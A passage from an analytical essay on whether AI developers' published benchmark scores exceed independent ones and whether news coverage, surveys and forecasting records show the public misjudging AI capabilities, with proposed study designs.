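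The trials had public funding, and Kaplan and Irvin found that company co-sponsorship was unrelated to favourable results, which weakens the case for blaming the excess in AI scores on profit alone. Their evidence on co-sponsorship is weak, because older papers often left out sponsors and companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 newer trials. Still, the decline in successes suggests that researchers who can choose among results tend to choose the best ones, even if their main funder has nothing to sell. The decline also has other possible explanations, such as a shortage of effective new heart drugs.

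### How to run the same test on AI developers

The closest equivalent of Oostrom's study would compare the scores one model receives on one benchmark from its developer, rival developers and independent testers. Rivals have the opposite interest to the developer, so if commercial interest biases reporting, the model should tend to score highest in its developer's table and lowest in its rivals', with independent scores in between. If outsiders simply lack the skill to get the best from the model, rivals and independent testers should both score it lower than its developer does, by similar amounts.

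The launch tables of September 2026 include a few cases where a developer and its rivals published scores for the same model on the same test. Claude Opus 5 scored lower in OpenAI's and Meta's tables than in Anthropic's on one test, but on another its score in Meta's table was almost twice the one in Anthropic's. A proper study would need many more of these comparisons, and it would have to exclude scores that rivals had copied from the developer. In *The novelty exposed*, only eight of the 40 reports came from developers that had rerun their rivals' models under a single setup.

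Researchers could compare developers with more and less at stake, such as companies and nonprofits like the Allen Institute for AI, or compare a company's flagship with its minor models. LLM Stats provides preliminary evidence of differences between companies. After adjusting for the general relationship between published and independent scores, it estimates an average excess of +0.05 for Anthropic, −0.10 for OpenAI, +0.45 for DeepSeek and +1.00 for a small company called Inception, on a standardised scale. The developers with the most money at stake don't show the largest excess. But a little-known company may gain more from one spectacular score than a famous one would, and Inception's figure is based on a single model.

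Such a study would need far more data than anyone has used so far. If the gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, as Donahue's interval implies, the study would need roughly 470 pairs of scores in each of two groups of developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between the groups. Reuel and colleagues found only 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported. Matching the test conditions more closely would reduce the variation, and halving the standard deviation would cut the number of pairs needed by three quarters.

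A before-and-after study of independent checks would be easier to interpret if it included benchmarks that remained unchecked. Suppose an independent body begins verifying one group of benchmarks, and the average excess of published scores over independent ones falls from 6 points to 2 in that group. Over the same period it falls from 6 to 5 on the other benchmarks, perhaps because test software has improved. The checks would then account for about 3 of the 4 points. If the excess fell as much for nonprofit developers as for companies, the likely cause would be the freedom to choose among results. If it fell only for companies, commercial interest would be a much better explanation.

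AI developers could also register their tests in advance, as medical researchers do, by listing the benchmarks, settings and number of runs for a new model before they see any results. Anyone could then compare that list with the results published at launch and see what was missing. The practice has barely begun. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to such a plan in their records of 635 benchmarks. The field was empty in every record, though the format was new and few developers would have had a chance to fill it in.

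## What the public comes to believe

The last premise of the charge is that biased reporting misleads the public. Few people read launch posts, so a developer's claim usually has to appear in the news to affect what most people believe. Researchers have studied news coverage and public beliefs separately, and their results don't fit the simple account that companies exaggerate, journalists repeat the exaggeration and the public overestimates AI.

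### From launch post to news story

Some company errors reach readers unchanged, as when TNW's launch coverage repeated OpenAI's mismatched ARC-AGI-3 comparison. To measure how much AI news depends on companies, researchers record the topic, tone and sources of each article in a large set.

The best-known study of this kind, from 2018, covered eight months of reporting in six British news outlets. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, adds that 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. He also cites a Canadian study that found few critical voices, and a review of 30 studies that found "largely positive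 evaluations and economic framing". He concludes that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that journalists often take claims about AI at face value.

American newspapers look more cautious in *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), which examined 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings. Grand promises were rare and usually limited to a sentence or two connected to someone from the company concerned. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common.

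The tone depended heavily on whom the journalist quoted.

| People quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The gap between 71% and 12% is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the quotations changed the tone. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company, while one covering police surveillance will call its critics, and the two stories would differ whoever was quoted. The newspaper also mattered. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% in The New York Times still stressed the downsides, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

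The third study, by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, covers The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the arrival of ChatGPT. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found fascination with ChatGPT but also a good deal of anxiety, including comparisons with nuclear weapons. The newspapers treated AI's arrival as inevitable and its consequences as uncertain. Magalhães doesn't think this excuses journalists, because presenting AI as inevitable still serves the companies that sell it.

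These findings conflict less than they seem to. A newspaper can run a story because a company announced something and still write it sceptically, so coverage can be led by industry without being hype. All three studies measured the articles' topics and tone, but none compared the articles' claims with what the systems could do, so an enthusiastic article may be accurate. None of the samples extends past 2023, so they can't show how journalists handled the launches of 2026.

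### What people think AI can do

Most large surveys measure how people use AI or feel about it, not what they think it can do. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 about their use of AI and the effects they expect from it, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers attitudes in two waves of about 1,300 adults each, in February and March and in June and July. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found mixed opinions of AI's risks and benefits. Someone may dread AI because they think it works or because they think it doesn't, so these answers are little help in judging whether the public has been led to overestimate it.

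Two questions in YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) come closer. In April 2026 the company asked 1,082 US citizens whether they were better or worse than an AI chatbot at picking stocks and at predicting the winners of national elections. The margin of error was 3.9 points.

| Task | I would do better | About the same | I would do worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking stocks | 16% | 13% | 35% | 36% |
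| Predicting US national election winners | 21% | 24% | 25% | 30% |

On elections, people probably underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, reported in July 2026 that AI models had drawn level with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, disputes how much skill this took. The test supplies market prices for some of its questions, and on those no forecaster, human or machine, had beaten the price by more than chance would explain. But a chatbot that merely copied a good market price would still do better than most people, and only a quarter of respondents expected to lose to one. (An ordinary chatbot may be weaker than the systems in that test.)

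Some people may have overestimated how well a chatbot can invest in stocks. Hardly anyone beats the stock market reliably, so there is little reason to think a chatbot can, yet 19% thought they would do "much worse" than one. Some of them may have had a low opinion of their own investing. On both questions, the largest group was unsure, which is reasonable and doesn't show that anyone has misled them.

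People can overestimate or underestimate AI because they generalise from too little evidence. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, a 2026 paper, cites experiments in which participants overestimated AI agents compared with themselves and treated separate agents as a single general intelligence, even after seeing evidence against it. When their first experience exposed a weakness, they underestimated the system. Such generalisations are unreliable because AI's abilities are unusually uneven. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes systems that reached gold-medal standard on mathematical olympiad questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. People who have seen only one of these results will expect too much or too little of AI on other tasks.

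Most people have also had little contact with the abilities that have improved fastest. In YouGov's survey, 60% had used AI to look up an answer but only 11% had used it for help with coding, and 31% said they never used AI tools.

### Predictions that can be checked

Beliefs about how fast AI will improve are easier to grade, because a dated prediction eventually turns out right or wrong. In 2022 a tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those forecasts with what happened. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Scores on three benchmarks, including MMLU, also rose further than most forecasters had expected. On average,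 the experts had given these four outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

These forecasters expected far more progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. A sample of the educated public did much worse than either group on the tournament's questions overall, though not all of these were about AI.

A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), puts the same questions to 339 experts and about 1,400 members of the public, with the public's answers reweighted to represent the US population. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts and more in 21%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2025, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The best models had scored above 90% on every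 tier by September 2026, so most of the experts and nearly all of the public had predicted saturation at least four years too late.

LEAP also asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which people had solved only one. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' estimates as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the public's were similar. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with Claude 14 months after the survey.

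An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't show that anyone judged badly. Some low estimates also reflected the prize's rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication, rather than doubts about AI. In their written reasons, forecasters who gave high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was "close to solving" one of the problems. Those who gave low estimates mostly ignored such statements or dismissed them as corporate talk. One expert instead cited the president of the institute that awards the prize, who thought that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. The forecasters who listened to the company were closer to the truth than those who listened to the neutral institute president, although Hassabis had a different problem in mind.

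Company leaders have been wrong in the other direction. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. A few months after that deadline, leading systems were still failing at simple visual tasks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. Evidently neither the experts nor the public had taken those predictions at face value, though they might have expected even less progress without them.

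The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about 2025. They should have been as likely as anyone to have absorbed the developers' optimism, because most had some background in AI and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
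|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

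(OpenAI's announcement of o3 raised two of the starting scores while the survey was open, FrontierMath to 24% and SWE-bench Verified to about 72%.)

Even these enthusiasts underestimated results more often than they overestimated them. The only benchmark they overestimated was SWE-bench Verified, whose faulty problems may have held scores down. They also overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%, but that forecast was about public opinion, not AI's abilities. Their largest benchmark error was underestimating the Cybench score. Many had reasoned that companies would be reluctant to publish a high score for hacking, giving too much weight to the incentive to look less capable that an earlier section described.

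Many of the benchmark results used to judge these beliefs are the developers' own, so if published scores are inflated, some of the apparent underestimates are too. But the forecasts for OSWorld and Cybench fell short by 13 and 20 points, while developers' scores exceeded independent ones by an average of 5 points in the higher of the two available estimates. The olympiad medal and the Riemann proof don't depend on self-reported benchmark scores.

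Forecasters have not always been too cautious. On the prediction site Metaculus, 118 people estimated how many of FrontierMath's open problems, which no human had solved, AI would have solved by May 1, 2026. *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* shows a probability of about 37% for two or more, and the answer was one or none. The successes above also all come from the same few years of rapid progress, so they are fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. If progress slows, forecasters with the same habits could start to overestimate it.

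### Studies of yesterday's models

Academic research also shapes public beliefs about AI, and it tends to make AI look weaker than it is. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched 112,303 papers for evaluations of language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and kept 18,574. It used Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks to compare the best model each paper had tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

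The median paper tested a model that was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points, so the typical paper's model was roughly a year out of date, and it is older still by the time anyone reads or cites the paper.

The wording makes this misleading. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested. They describe an invented but realistic case in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without letting it reason at length or use tools. The abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper prints "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads it reasonably concludes that AI can't do the job. Everyone involved had grounds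 for what they said, except that the model's name was dropped along the way. Of the full papers on models that can switch extended reasoning on or off, only 21.2% reported which setting was used.

The headline gap may be too large. Few papers include test dates, so the researchers had to estimate most of them, and a date estimated too late makes a model look more outdated than it was. In the 746 papers that included a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, though authors who record the date may also be more careful about choosing a current model. An AI model extracted the information from the papers, and the researchers checked it mainly against other AI models because they couldn't afford a large panel of people. They also didn't repeat the evaluations with newer systems, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change.

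Still, out-of-date evidence can distort beliefs far more than inflated scores do. The best score on OSWorld rose by 48 points during 2025. Someone relying on a year-old figure at the end of that year would have underestimated it by nearly ten times the average excess in published scores. Most of the academics who chose older models had no model to sell. Gringras and Salahshoor did not test why the academics made that choice, but mention slow publication and lack of access as possible reasons.

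These errors don't necessarily cancel out. An investor who reads launch posts and a hospital manager who reads medical journals may be misinformed in opposite directions, and both could make bad decisions even if the average of their beliefs is accurate.

### Able and useful

Some disagreements about whether the public is misled are really about how useful AI is. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). If activity rises by 180% and releases by 30%, each release involves more than twice as much activity as before. Writing code is one step in making software, and people still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade someone to use it.

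A developer could therefore report a coding score accurately and still leave a customer expecting far too much. The customer would be right about what the model can do but wrong to assume that output would grow in proportion, and better benchmark reporting wouldn't correct that mistake. A manager who sees only a 30% rise in releases would also be wrong to infer that the models can barely code.

Revenue, however, suggests that customers were finding more use for AI than even its admirers had predicted, although companies also pay for tools they are only trying out. AI Digest's forecasters predicted benchmark scores well but expected about half the revenue that the three companies were earning by the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that the forecasters started from an outdated revenue figure, but calculates that correcting it would have raised their forecast only to about $19 billion.

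In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), 58% of 1,741 voters said in February that AI had made their lives "noticeably different" from a few years earlier. They could have meant a helpful assistant at work, a lost job or a stream of fake videos, so their answers don't show how capable they think the models are.

### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to isolate the effect of developers' claims on public belief. Surveys taken before and after a launch can't isolate it, because people are also using the new models, hearing about layoffs and talking to colleagues. *AI as We Describe It*, a 2025 paper on how people portray language models in health, cites research finding that Americans saw AI as competent, and increasingly so. Both advertising and actual improvements in AI would produce that trend.

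*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports the closest thing to a suitable experiment. Participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of articles and then answered again. Some packets described AI in human terms, some didn't, and others emphasised catastrophic risks. The experiment can show whether what people read changes what they think, but it didn't vary the accuracy of a company's claims.

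A similar experiment could test the fourth premise directly. Researchers would first measure how often a commercial model completes an ordinary task, such as fixing a certain kind of software bug, using the version and settings that customers get. They would then randomly assign people to read different accounts of the model and ask each person, "Out of 100 tasks like this one, how many would it complete?" The results below are invented and assume the true answer is 60.

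| What the group reads | Average answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 40 | −20 |
| Independent test results | 58 | −2 |
| The developer's launch table | 70 | +10 |
| A news story based on the launch table | 75 | +15 |

In this example, the launch table misleads readers by leaving their estimates 12 points higher than independent results would have, and the news story adds another 5. Yet readers of the table are still closer to the truth than people who read nothing. An exaggerated claim can make the public's beliefs more accurate if people start out underestimating AI, which the forecasting record suggests is a real possibility. The claim is still a distortion, and it would do more harm to people who were already well informed.

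The experiment wouldn't need to be large. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 390 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between groups. Researchers could also show the same table to two more groups, telling one that it came from the developer and the other that it came from an independent laboratory. If the first group's answers were much lower, readers would already be discounting company claims, and the researchers could see whether the discount was too small, about right or so large that people were ignoring good evidence. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether any of the effect lasted.
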